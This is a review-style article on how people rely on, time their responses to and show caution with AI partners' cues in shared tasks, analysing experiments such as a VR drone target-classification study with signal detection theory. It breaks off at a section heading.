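# How people adapt their behaviour to an AI partner's cues: reliance, timing and caution in shared tasks

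## What is studied and how it is measured

People behave differently when they share a task with an artificial agent than when they do it alone. Research on human-AI interaction measures the difference by how far people follow the agent's signals, how fast they respond, how they move and how much risk they accept. The subject grew out of engineering psychology, which studied pilots and plant operators working with autopilots and alarms long before anyone called such machines teammates. It now includes robots, automated vehicles and software agents. The shared work is usually called human-agent teaming, which *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines as people and agents pursuing shared goals, dividing responsibilities and coordinating as they go. The paper reviews 133 studies and excludes experiments in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. The distinction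 between teammate and tool is hard to maintain in practice, since a warning light and a pointing robot can prompt the same button press.

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had participants act as drone operators in virtual reality. Each participant looked out from a drone flying 25 metres above a darkened landscape and judged whether each object it passed on the ground was a target. As an object came into view, a reticle (the aiming mark of a gunsight) appeared over it, red if the AI had classified the object as a target and blue if it had not. The experimenters told participants that the colour was there to help, that the AI was not perfect and that the final judgement was their own. Participants had two and a half seconds from the reticle's appearance to press one of two joystick buttons, as quickly and accurately as they could. The reticle turned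 white for the last half second as a warning, and any later answer counted as a miss. The experimenters had programmed the AI with a fixed share of errors, so they knew on every trial whether the colour was right.

The AI in this task is an AI partner, meaning an artificial agent that acts or signals in the same task as a person, towards a shared goal. The reticle's colour is its cue. A cue is anything the partner does or shows that the person can use, such as a red reticle, a robot's pause or a car's slow roll towards a crossing.

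These studies look at three kinds of behaviour. Reliance means acting on the partner's output or leaving part of the task to it, as when the drone operator presses "target" for an object she would have let pass without the red mark. Timing covers when she presses, and whether she responds as soon as she sees the colour or looks again first. Caution means giving up speed or gain to lower the chance of error or loss. The operator can do little to be cautious except use more of her two and a half seconds, but a driver can leave a longer gap and a pedestrian can wait at the kerb. In the balloon task, a laboratory game in which every pump earns money until the balloon bursts, a player can stop pumping early.

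### Trust, reliance and calibration

A person's trust in an AI can easily differ from their reliance on it, so an operator who follows the red reticle may not trust the AI. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. The review links the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, a person may trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. In the drone task, an operator who trusts the AI completely might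 still answer before she has taken in the colour. Another, who thinks the AI is poor, might follow it because the ground is too dark to see anything better.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Lee and See report that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to sort people by how complacent they were likely to be about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people rated as more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while those rated as less complacent detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what their scores would suggest.

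The terms for inappropriate reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of the field. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard to what is left for the human operator to do. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers outright.

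Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. If an alarm detects 95% of dangerous states but also sounds in 5% of safe ones, and the danger is present one time in a thousand, fewer than two in a hundred alarms will be true. An operator who learns to ignore such an alarm will usually be right, but will also ignore it when the danger is real.

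Lee and See link misuse and disuse through calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is called overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is called distrust and may lead to disuse. Resolution and specificity also matter for experiments. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator who trusted an AI that was right 78% of the time as much as one that was right 90% of the time would have poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a person might trust a navigation aid on open water but doubt it near the coast.

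More recent work often applies the idea of calibration to behaviour instead of attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Over-reliance is then accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. This definition is stricter than requiring people to follow a cue as often as it is right. Suppose a cue is right 78% of the time. Someone who followed it on a random 78% of trials and did the opposite on the rest would seem perfectly calibrated, but would be right on only 66% of trials, fewer than if they had followed it every time. The definition may also be too strict, because a person can have good reason to accept advice that turns out to be wrong. The mathematics of detection can show when this is the case.

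### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

People can learn from a warning system's silence as well as from its alarms, and Meyer (2001) noted that they might respond to the two differently. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* describes an experiment in which students did a visual detection task, resembling the control of a production plant, with the help of a warning indicator. Meyer varied how informative the warning was and how close it was to what the students were judging. The students adjusted only partly to how informative it was. They kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment, and found them particularly hard to ignore when the display merged the warning with the information they needed. Meyer suggested that users' trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, which he called compliance and reliance.

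*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) treats compliance and reliance, previously described as dimensions of trust, as forms of response. Compliance is acting when an alarm occurs, and reliance is refraining from action when there is no alarm. The paper analyses both against what a rational user would do. Its running example is a cockpit warning light for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot who acts when the light comes on complies with the warning, and a pilot who does nothing about ice because the light is off relies on it.

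The two responses can change separately, since frequent false alarms give people a reason to doubt a system's alarms but not its silence. The evidence on whether people respond this way is mixed. In a set of 2026 experiments on road hazards, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants largely ignored the cues when the errors included false alarms, whether the cues were more or less reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that compliance fell as false alarms rose, while others found that it stayed about the same.

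Meyer uses "reliance" more narrowly than the ordinary sense, which covers acting on any kind of output from a partner. In the drone task, the operator shows what Meyer calls compliance when she presses "target" under a red reticle, and what he calls reliance when she lets an object pass under a blue one. Both are reliance in the ordinary sense. The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends Meyer's terms because they describe observable behaviour without implying a cause. The drawback is that an unusual amount of either behaviour can point to misuse or disuse, and which one it is cannot be told from the count alone.

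Measuring compliance also requires a comparison with how people act without the system. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* counts a person as complying with a warning system only if the system makes a necessary action more likely. If the system makes the action less likely, the response is reactance. By this standard, pressing "target" under 90% of correct red reticles does not establish that an operator is complying, because she might have pressed it just as often without the colour.

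### What experiments record

The same difficulty affects the simplest measure of reliance, the rate at which people agree with the AI. Two independent judges who are both fairly good will often agree by chance. If a colour cue is right 78% of the time, an operator who is right 83% of the time and never looks at it will still agree with it on about 68% of trials. Researchers therefore separate agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice, and many ask for the person's own answer before they show the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the person was right at first, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start give no evidence of reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise calculates how often people accept right and wrong advice from cases where they first disagreed with it. When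 participants gave no first answer, it estimates how often they switched by using a control group that worked without AI.

Asking people for two answers changes the task, because those who have committed to a first judgement may defend it. An operator with two and a half seconds has no time to judge twice, so fast tasks need another baseline, usually a block of trials or a separate group in which people work without the AI partner.

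Response time, the interval between a signal and the person's action, is probably the easiest measure to misread, although it looks the most objective. People can respond faster if they accept more errors. If they answer in 0.9 seconds with 80% accuracy when working with one AI partner, and in 1.3 seconds with 88% accuracy when working with another, the difference may only reflect a change in how they balance speed and accuracy. The result is more informative when speed and accuracy both improve or both worsen. A slow response can also have opposite meanings. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often taken an unacceptably slow response to an automation error as a sign of complacency, meaning that the person was not watching. In the drone task, the same delay might mean that the operator noticed a conflict between the colour and the object and was trying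 to resolve it.

Response times also depend on which event starts the clock. In some blocks of the drone experiment, the colour appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds after the object was detected. If the colour appeared 1.3 seconds after the reticle and the operator answered 0.6 seconds later, her response time would be 0.6 seconds measured from the colour but 1.9 seconds measured from the reticle. Deadlines also distort response times when late answers count as misses, because an operator's hesitation is then recorded as errors.

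When a person and an AI partner control something together continuously, there may be no separate decisions to count, so researchers record control actions such as key presses, steering movements or corrections. Daronnat (2021), in *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used a missile-defence game in which an agent aimed and the player could override it, and took the time players spent correcting the agent as an inverse measure of reliance. This measure runs throughout the task, whereas a questionnaire before or after the task misses how trust changes during it, and one in the middle distracts the player. But players will correct an agent more if it errs more, even when their attitude to it has not changed. A low rate of correction may come from confidence, inattention or resignation.

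Studies of people who walk, drive or work beside a machine record their speed, path, clearance (the distance between the person and the machine or an obstacle) and time headway. Headway is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by one's own speed. A driver 45 metres behind another car at 30 metres per second has a headway of 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the same gap gives 2.25 seconds, so a driver who slows down for a bend appears more cautious without having thought about the car ahead. Similarly, clearance depends on the width of the corridor, and a slow robot in a narrow aisle slows down everyone behind it. These measures indicate caution only when the person could have moved faster or closer and chose not to. An average can also hide the one close pass that mattered.

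Most of the comparisons come from two experimental designs. In a within-subject design, each person works under every condition, which removes differences between people from the comparison but lets practice, fatigue and earlier conditions affect later results. In a between-subjects design, each person works under only one condition, which prevents this carry-over but requires more people because individual differences add noise. Baker and colleagues used a within-subject design with 17 people and two AI settings. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, divided 80 students into four groups that differed in the quality of a decision aid and in whether students learned after each decision if they had been right. Every student first did the task alone, which provided a baseline for each person.

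### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well a person sees from how readily they say "yes". It supposes that each look at an object produces some amount of evidence, and that the amount varies at random. Targets produce more on average than non-targets, but the two bell curves overlap. The person says "target" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Two rates then describe the person's answers: the hit rate H, the share of targets that the person calls targets, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-targets that the person calls targets. Sensitivity is

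d' = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A person with a negative criterion says "target" on weak evidence, while a person with a positive criterion needs stronger evidence.

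For example, an operator might score 95% hits and 40% false alarms after a "target" cue, which gives a sensitivity of 1.64 + 0.25, or about 1.90, and a criterion of about −0.70. After a "non-target" cue, she might score 60% hits and 5% false alarms. Her sensitivity is still about 1.90, but her criterion is now +0.70. The cue changes how much evidence she needs to report a target, but not how well she can tell targets from non-targets.

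Whether the cue has moved her too far depends on how accurate it is. An ideal operator says "target" when the evidence favours a target by more than a certain threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI output for mistakes, gives this threshold as the odds against what one is looking for, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in the two kinds of error. Suppose targets and non-targets are equally common, both kinds of error are equally serious, and the cue is right 78% of the time, the reliability that Baker and colleagues programmed into the faster of their two AI settings. After a "target" cue, the threshold is then 0.22 to 0.78, or about 0.28. Dividing its natural logarithm, −1.27, by the sensitivity, 1.90, gives −0.67 on the scale of c. After a "non-target" cue, the same steps give +0.67. If the cue's errors are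 independent of the operator's own, her −0.70 and +0.70 are almost exactly what an ideal user of this cue would show.

Her results look worse if we count only the trials on which the cue was wrong. She answers correctly 95% of the time when the cue is right and 60% when it is wrong. With the same sensitivity, a neutral criterion and no cue, she would be right about 83% of the time, so wrong cues lower her accuracy by 23 percentage points. But only 22% of trials have wrong cues, and she is right on about 87% of all trials. The table compares her with people of the same sensitivity who shift their criterion by other amounts.

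| Size of the criterion shift | Correct when the cue is right | Correct when the cue is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the cue) | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 77% | 85% |
| 0.7 (the operator) | 95% | 60% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 29% | 84% |
| Follows the cue every time | 100% | 0% | 78% |

The person who shifts by only 0.2 resists wrong cues far better than the operator but does worse overall. Scoring every accepted wrong cue as over-reliance would therefore rank these people in the wrong order. Using an imperfect cue at all leads to some errors on wrong-cue trials, so these errors alone do not prove over-reliance, and a lower rate of them can be a sign of disuse. The less accurate people are unaided, the more of these errors they make even when they use the cue ideally. Someone who would be right 79% of the time unaided, and who used the same 78% cue ideally, would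 be right on only half of the wrong-cue trials. In the drone experiment, accuracy fell to 50.2% when the fast AI misled people, but that figure alone cannot settle whether they followed it too much.

The calculation rests on assumptions that experiments regularly break. Each block of the drone task held 20 targets and 30 non-targets, so the ideal criterion would be about −0.45 after a "target" cue and +0.88 after a "non-target" cue. An operator who seemed slow to accept "target" cues and quick to accept "non-target" cues might only have learned that targets were rarer. The relative seriousness of the two kinds of error has as strong an effect. If missing a target were three times as bad as a false alarm, and base rates were equal again, the ideal values would be −1.25 and +0.09. An ideal operator would then wrongly confirm about 62% of the non-targets that the AI had marked as targets. *Measuring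 the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as a criterion that lets through more errors than the stakes justify.

The assumption that the AI and the operator make errors independently is the most fragile. If the same shadow fools both, the cue gives the operator less information than its 78% accuracy suggests, and the ideal shift is smaller. Data are also scarce for the trials on which the AI is wrong. Over three blocks of the drone task, an AI that is right 78% of the time will wrongly mark about 13 targets and 20 non-targets for each operator, so one press can change the hit rate on those targets by eight percentage points. Rates of 0 or 1 occur often in such small samples and make z infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

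Experiments on perception support the idea that cues change people's decision criterion more than what they see. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, people judged which way a set of striped patches tilted on average, with a cue before or after the patches that predicted the answer. A simple model that only moved the criterion, by four degrees of tilt for early cues and six for late ones, reproduced the cues' effects. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* varied how common each answer was instead of showing a partner's advice, and compared people's criterion shifts with the ideal ones. Both autistic and non-autistic participants strayed further from the ideal when the image was faint. Faint images may be demanding because the ideal shift is a logarithm divided by sensitivity, so halving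 the sensitivity doubles the shift a person ought to make. An operator working with faint images has the most to gain from a cue and may well use it least efficiently.

Wiczorek and Meyer used the criterion to measure Meyer's two responses directly. Students inspected pictures of bars and decided whether each product was faulty, first alone and then with a red "sort out" or green "pass" cue. Compliance is the criterion when working alone minus the criterion after a red cue. Reliance, in Meyer's sense, is the criterion after a green cue minus the criterion when working alone. The students' own sensitivity averaged 1.79. The study used two aids, one more sensitive than the students (2.6, with cues that were right 90% of the time) and one less sensitive (1.05, with cues that were right 70% of the time).

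With the better aid and feedback on each decision, students shifted by 1.1 after red and 1.2 after green, close to the ideal of about 1.2 for independent errors. Without feedback, they shifted by only 0.8 and 0.6, and student and aid together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, well below that of the aid alone. This underuse of the aid is called disuse. Students rated their trust on a single item after training with the aid, and these ratings correlated modestly with their later shift after green cues (r = 0.31) but not with their shift after red ones. Confidence in their own judgement correlated with neither shift.

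With the worse aid, student and machine together reached a sensitivity of 1.6, less than the students had achieved alone. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse and argue that the students should have ignored the aid. The size of the shifts does not fully support this. A weak cue still carries some information if its errors are independent, and the ideal shift for this one is about 0.5. The students shifted by 0.5 to 0.6 after red and by 0.2 to 0.5 after green. Someone with the same eyesight who consistently shifted by these amounts should have reached a joint sensitivity of about 2.0. The averages may combine students who followed the aid far too much with others who hardly used it, or the same student may have followed it on one trial and overruled it on the next for no good reason. The students may also have looked less carefully at the bars when there was a coloured cue underneath.

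## Experiments that vary the speed and accuracy of an AI's cues

The drone experiment compared two AI partners. One coloured the reticle at once and was right 78% of the time. The other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to colour it and was right 90% of the time. Baker and colleagues predicted that the fast AI would cause "blind compliance", in which operators press the button that matches the colour without judging the object. They predicted that the slow AI would cause "cognitive conflict", in which a late colour contradicts a judgement the operator has begun to form.

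| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators correct when the cue was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Operators correct when the cue was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Difference | 36.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Operators correct overall | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy from copying the colour every time | 78% | 90% |

The overall figures combine the reported accuracies with the programmed error rates. They suggest that the operators were barely more accurate with the fast AI than it would have been alone, and that they would have been slightly more accurate with the slow AI if they had copied it every time.

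### Blind compliance or poor visibility

Baker and colleagues treat the 50.2% as evidence that operators bypassed their own vision. But operators who complied blindly on every trial would have scored 0% when the cue was wrong, so at most some of the answers were blind. If operators copied the colour on some trials and ignored it on the rest, the share of trials on which they copied it equals their accuracy with correct cues minus their accuracy with wrong ones, which is 37% for the fast AI and 29% for the slow one. On the remaining trials, they would have been right 80% of the time in the fast blocks and 86% in the slow ones. On this estimate, operators copied the fast AI somewhat more often, which supports a mild version of the prediction.

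The signal detection model fits the same four percentages without any blind answers. In this model, the colour shifted the operators' criterion by about the same amount with the fast AI (0.56) as with the slow one (0.51), but their sensitivity was 1.1 in the fast blocks and 1.6 in the slow blocks. The ideal shifts at those sensitivities would be about 1.1 and 1.4, so the operators would have used both cues too little. These are averages over 17 people who may have behaved quite differently from one another, and four percentages are not enough to choose between the two models.

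According to both models, operators judged the objects better in the slow blocks. They did better whether the colour was right or wrong. If the delay had only made them less willing to follow the AI, they would have done worse when the colour was right. One plausible reason for the improvement is that operators keep looking at the object while they wait for the colour.

The effect of delay is hard to isolate in this design because speed and accuracy changed together. The slow AI was right more often, which should have led operators to follow it more. Its colour seems to have influenced them slightly less, so the delay probably weakened the cue. Testing a fast and a slow AI at both levels of accuracy would have shown by how much.

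### Answers given before the cue

The delay could have weakened the cue because some operators answered before the colour appeared, not because they felt any conflict. Anyone who answered within 0.9 seconds after the reticle appeared had no colour to follow. Baker and colleagues do not separate these answers from later ones, and they report no response times for either AI. If about a fifth of the answers in the slow blocks came before the colour, operators who had seen the colour would have copied the slow AI as often as the fast one.

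The paper describes the operators as hesitating under the slow AI, but this is an inference from their accuracy. The analysed recordings of brain activity cannot show a reaction to the delayed colour, because the segments end 0.8 seconds after the reticle appears, before any delayed colour is shown.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) shows how much it can matter whether people chose their answers before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. In its emergency medicine task, participants decided against a countdown whether a patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery, and an AI recommendation appeared partway through. When the recommendation was right, participants ended with the right answer in 132 of 203 cases. They had chosen it before the recommendation appeared in 88 of those, switched to it afterwards in 15, and first answered after seeing the recommendation in 29. When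 the recommendation was wrong, 34 final answers were wrong too, but participants had chosen 26 of them before they saw it. The AI could therefore have caused at most eight of these errors, though counting every match with wrong advice as over-reliance would attribute all 34 to it.

### Darkness and simulated teams

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used the same drone task but varied how well operators could see. Three blocks were in midday light and three were in half that light with a lower sun. The AI's colour cue appeared immediately in both conditions. Operators were slower and less accurate in the dimmer light, though the paper does not give the size of either difference. When the AI was wrong in the dimmer light, operators were right 43.5% of the time.

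Chance is a poor standard for judging the trials the paper calls "deception", where it stresses that some results fell below chance, because these trials were selected for the AI being wrong. The paper does not state how often the AI was right overall, but its results for pairs of operators imply about 84%. By the same signal detection calculation, an ideal user of that cue, with eyesight like the operators', would have been right on only about a quarter of these trials.

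Operators' confidence was also a poor guide to whether the AI had misled them. In dark trials where the AI's cue was wrong, they were correct about 31% of the time when they reported very low confidence and about 58% of the time when they reported very high confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.16.

Both papers describe a sample of 17 people kept from an original 20, 10 of them women, with a mean age of 24.2, so they may report on the same people. The 2026 paper is also inconsistent about the lighting. Its design section describes every block as dark, but its procedure section describes the alternating low-workload and high-workload blocks of the earlier study. If the slow AI appeared in the brighter blocks, the light alone could explain why operators saw better with that AI.

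Both papers also report results for simulated teams. The researchers combined the answers that operators had given alone, for every possible group of two, four, six and eight. In the dark, a majority vote of eight operators was right on 42.6% of wrong-cue trials, no better than the average individual. Voting usually cancels out individual errors, but not when the same wrong colour biases everyone in the same direction.

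In the 2026 study, when the AI's cue was wrong, teams of eight were right on 74.1% of trials with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that the fast AI produced shared errors and that the slow AI allowed teams to recover. The 100% figure is based on few objects, since an AI that is right 90% of the time makes only about 15 errors in three blocks of 50 objects. The paper's 11.7 million simulated decisions reuse the answers of the same 17 people.

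These teams also weighted each vote by response time. In the 2025 paper, quicker answers counted for more. If the 2026 paper used the same rule, the slow-AI teams gave the most weight to answers people gave before the colour appeared, when it could not have misled them. If every vote had counted equally, eight independent people who were each right 61% of the time would reach a correct majority only about 73% of the time.

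The same weighting fits poorly with the idea that people complied reflexively with the fast AI. If people had followed the AI most blindly when they answered fastest, giving those answers more weight should have made the teams worse than the average operator. Instead, it raised them from 50% to 74%. Errors concentrated on a few objects could also produce this pattern, but the paper does not report results for individual objects.

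### False alarms and misses

The accuracies on wrong-cue trials combine two kinds of cue error. A red reticle over a harmless object is a false alarm, and a blue one over a target is a miss. If false alarms are frequent, operators have reason to doubt only the red cues, and if misses are frequent, only the blue ones. The combined accuracies cannot show whether operators adjusted in this way.

The difference can be large even when overall accuracy is the same. Suppose an AI makes 33 errors in 150 trials, 60 of which have targets, so it is right 78% of the time. If every error is a false alarm, the AI marks 93 objects red, including all 60 targets, and the 57 objects it marks blue are all harmless. If every error is a miss, it marks only 27 objects red, all of them targets, and 33 of the 123 objects it marks blue are also targets.

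An ideal operator who would be correct about 80% of the time alone would reach about 88% with the first AI and 86% with the second. The AI with false alarms is slightly more useful because it leaves fewer objects in doubt. Its advantage grows if missing a target is worse than raising a false alarm.

People may not get this benefit. An operator who ignored an AI prone to false alarms, as most participants did in the road-hazard experiments, would return to about 80% and lose the AI's most useful information, which is that blue objects are safe. Response times could reveal this change early. Growing doubt about alarms should first slow responses to red objects, while a general loss of trust should also slow responses to blue ones.

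### Delays before and after advice

In slower tasks, people usually get the AI's advice before they decide, even when it is delayed. The delay can still affect what they think of the advice and give them time to think for themselves.

The best-known evidence that slowness reduces reliance comes from seven online studies by Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In the third, 486 people imagined forecasting sales with advice from either a colleague or an algorithm. On a seven-point scale, they rated a colleague's slow predictions as much more accurate than quick ones (4.85 against 3.34), but an algorithm's slow predictions as slightly less accurate (4.69 against 4.91). Most participants thought that forecasting was hard for people and easy for algorithms, so they took slowness as a sign of care only when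 the prediction came from a colleague.

The last study showed 200 people an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches in England's second-tier league. Each prediction had a response time of either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. Participants then picked three predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. Of the 600 picks, 381 (63.5%) were fast predictions. Americans, who knew less about the league, picked fast predictions more often than British participants did (67.6% against 59.3%).

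The delays in these studies were descriptions or numbers on a screen, so nobody had to wait. Participants in the football task also had little other information for judging the predictions. The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so participants did no worse on average by picking the fast predictions. The effect on algorithms was also inconsistent. Efendić and colleagues varied the difficulty of the prediction in two further experiments with 100 people each. Participants rated slow answers to difficult questions as more accurate, but speed had no significant effect on their ratings of algorithms as such.

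Real waiting produced a different result. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) questioned whether a fast response is always desirable when an algorithm helps with an important decision such as parole. Park (2020) reported related experiments in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, in which people made simple visual judgements with algorithms of different quality and speed. People followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms were slower. In interviews, participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and compare their own method with the algorithm's. The drone operators' results look similar, since they did better with the slow AI whether it was right or wrong.

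More time to think does not always help people tell good advice from bad. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision were more likely to stick to their own answer when it was right, but less likely to accept the AI's advice when that was right. They seem to have favoured their own judgement in general. But the extra time may not have caused this, because participants chose how long to take, and people who already disagree with the AI may well take longer.

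*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested two 10-second pauses. When a user's trust in the AI fell below 5 out of 10, an "AI is thinking" message appeared before the advice. This neither reduced inappropriate reliance nor improved the accuracy of final decisions. When trust rose above 8, users saw the advice and then had to wait before deciding, which reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. Because the two pauses applied to people with opposite levels of trust, the experiment cannot show whether the second worked better because users had advice to evaluate or because their trust was high.

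A chatbot's delay seems to affect users' opinions more than their behaviour. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people write or give advice with the help of a chatbot whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent, how often they copied the replies or how much they trusted them. But people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds (5.76 against 6.09 and 6.11 out of 7), the reverse of what Efendić and colleagues found for algorithms. The difference may come from the tasks, since people might think writing takes a chatbot more effort than forecasting takes an algorithm. The chatbot study did not vary whether the replies were right, so it cannot show whether a delay leads people to rely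 on AI more wisely.

### When the agent acts first

When an agent can act as well as advise, its speed also matters because it may finish a task before the person has started. Goodman, Miller and colleagues studied this in *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance* (2016), using a tablet game called Space Navigator. A new spaceship appeared every two seconds, and the player drew a route to its planet with a finger. Players gained points for arrivals and bonuses, and lost points for collisions and for entering no-fly zones. If the player had not drawn a route within two seconds, the agent drew a straight line to the planet, ignoring anything in the way.

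With the agent, the average number of first routes that the 36 players drew in a five-minute game fell from 126 to 23, and the number they redrew rose from 22 to 44. Players supervised the agent, letting it go first and correcting its work. The researchers had expected them to keep drawing most of the routes and leave the rest to the agent when they were too busy. Players' average score rose by 39% with the agent, from 5,802 to 8,043.

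Some of this change was unavoidable, because players needed 2.6 seconds on average to choose a ship and draw its route, and a new ship appeared every two seconds. Letting the agent draw simple routes and fixing the bad ones made sense, at least for the score. Players also varied widely in how many first routes they drew, with a standard deviation of 24, slightly more than the mean.

The experiment only compared a two-second agent with no agent, so Goodman and colleagues built a computer simulation from the players' data to predict the effect of a slower one. Simulated players drew between 2% and 20% of first routes when the agent was as fast as they were or faster, and between 50% and 95% when it was much slower. Slowing the agent from 5.6 to 8.6 seconds lowered the score by 10%. The researchers suggest that a designer might accept a lower score to keep people involved enough to notice the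 agent's errors.

The simulation provides little evidence that people would behave this way. Goodman and colleagues had no data on how reliance changes with the agent's speed, so they assumed that the chance of a player leaving a ship to the agent falls by about 11 percentage points for every extra second of delay. This assumption largely produces the prediction that people do more when the agent is slower. The simulation matched the real games closely, but only at the two-second delay from which its data came. Changing the assumed rate by 10% made little difference to the score, though it changed the number of routes that players drew by up to 10 when the delay was 8.6 seconds. Goodman and colleagues call for experiments with people to test the prediction.

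### Withholding uncertain cues

Designers can also have an AI withhold cues when its confidence is low. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on the 60% of objects for which its confidence is high, and 60% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 78%. An operator who would be right 79% of the time alone can reach at most about 85% when shown every cue with no way to tell which ones are high-confidence. The same operator can reach 86.4% if the AI withholds its low-confidence cues, and 86.7% if it shows every cue with an accurate confidence rating. Withholding therefore loses very little information, and the operator does not have to weigh the AI's confidence in a hurry.

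Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior*, used this rule in an agent introduced to players as a "wingman". Players wore an extended-reality headset, which surrounds the user with virtual objects, and defended a mothership by shooting enemy ships without hitting friendly ones. The agent had to use the player's shots to learn which ships were enemies. One version also used brain activity recorded as the player looked at each ship. The agent gave no cues until its estimates clearly separated the most likely enemies from the rest. It then pointed towards suspected enemies outside the player's view, outlined those in view and helped the player aim.

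In one study, the type of enemy stayed the same throughout each round, while in another it changed partway through without warning. Each study compared both versions of the agent with no agent and with an agent that always marked attacking enemies correctly. The table shows how many enemies players hit per minute in their first three and last three rounds. The second column counts only hits on the new enemy type after the change.

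| Group | Same enemy throughout | After an unannounced change |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 6.7, rising to 7.6 | 12.5, rising to 14.0 |
| Agent learning from shots | 4.8, rising to 6.1 | 12.9, rising to 14.9 |
| Agent learning from shots and brain activity | 4.6, rising to 6.5 | 11.8, rising to 16.0 |
| Always-correct agent | 2.8, rising to 4.3 | 21.6, rising to 24.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise improvement within the session, which was largest for players whose agent used brain activity. They argue that absolute scores mostly reflect individual skill. But they had balanced the groups for skill, and in the first of these studies players without an agent still hit the most enemies throughout. The larger improvement is also less certain than the significance tests suggest. Improvement was significant in the brain-activity group and not in the group without an agent, but the two improvements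 differed by only about 1.7 standard errors. The evidence is stronger for when the enemy changed, where the difference was about 2.8 standard errors and the brain-activity group finished ahead of the players without an agent. Each group had only 8 to 13 players.

Neither study shows whether silence helped, because no group had the same agent without the silence rule. The always-correct agent is a poor comparison because it marked many more ships and never had to learn. Silence was also only a partial safeguard. In the study where the enemy stayed the same, the brain-activity agent's four strongest cues became reliably correct only after an average of 74.5 seconds of each 120-second round.

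Reliance in Meyer's sense is justified only if silence means that the system has found no danger. If an agent also withholds cues when it is uncertain, its silence no longer gives that assurance. A player who took silence to mean that no enemies were near would relax just when the agent's estimate of their positions was least certain. A separate signal for uncertainty, such as a grey reticle in the drone task, would avoid this confusion, but the operator would then have a third colour to interpret before the deadline.

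## Experiments that vary how the partner moves and chooses

A partner that moves through the same space as a person provides cues even without a coloured marker. The person can see where it is heading, how fast it is moving and which object it has gone after, and can plan around it. The partner's next action depends on its policy, the rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Researchers can change the policy while keeping the partner's appearance and movement the same, to test whether people act differently beside partners that make different choices.

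### A herding game with three kinds of partner

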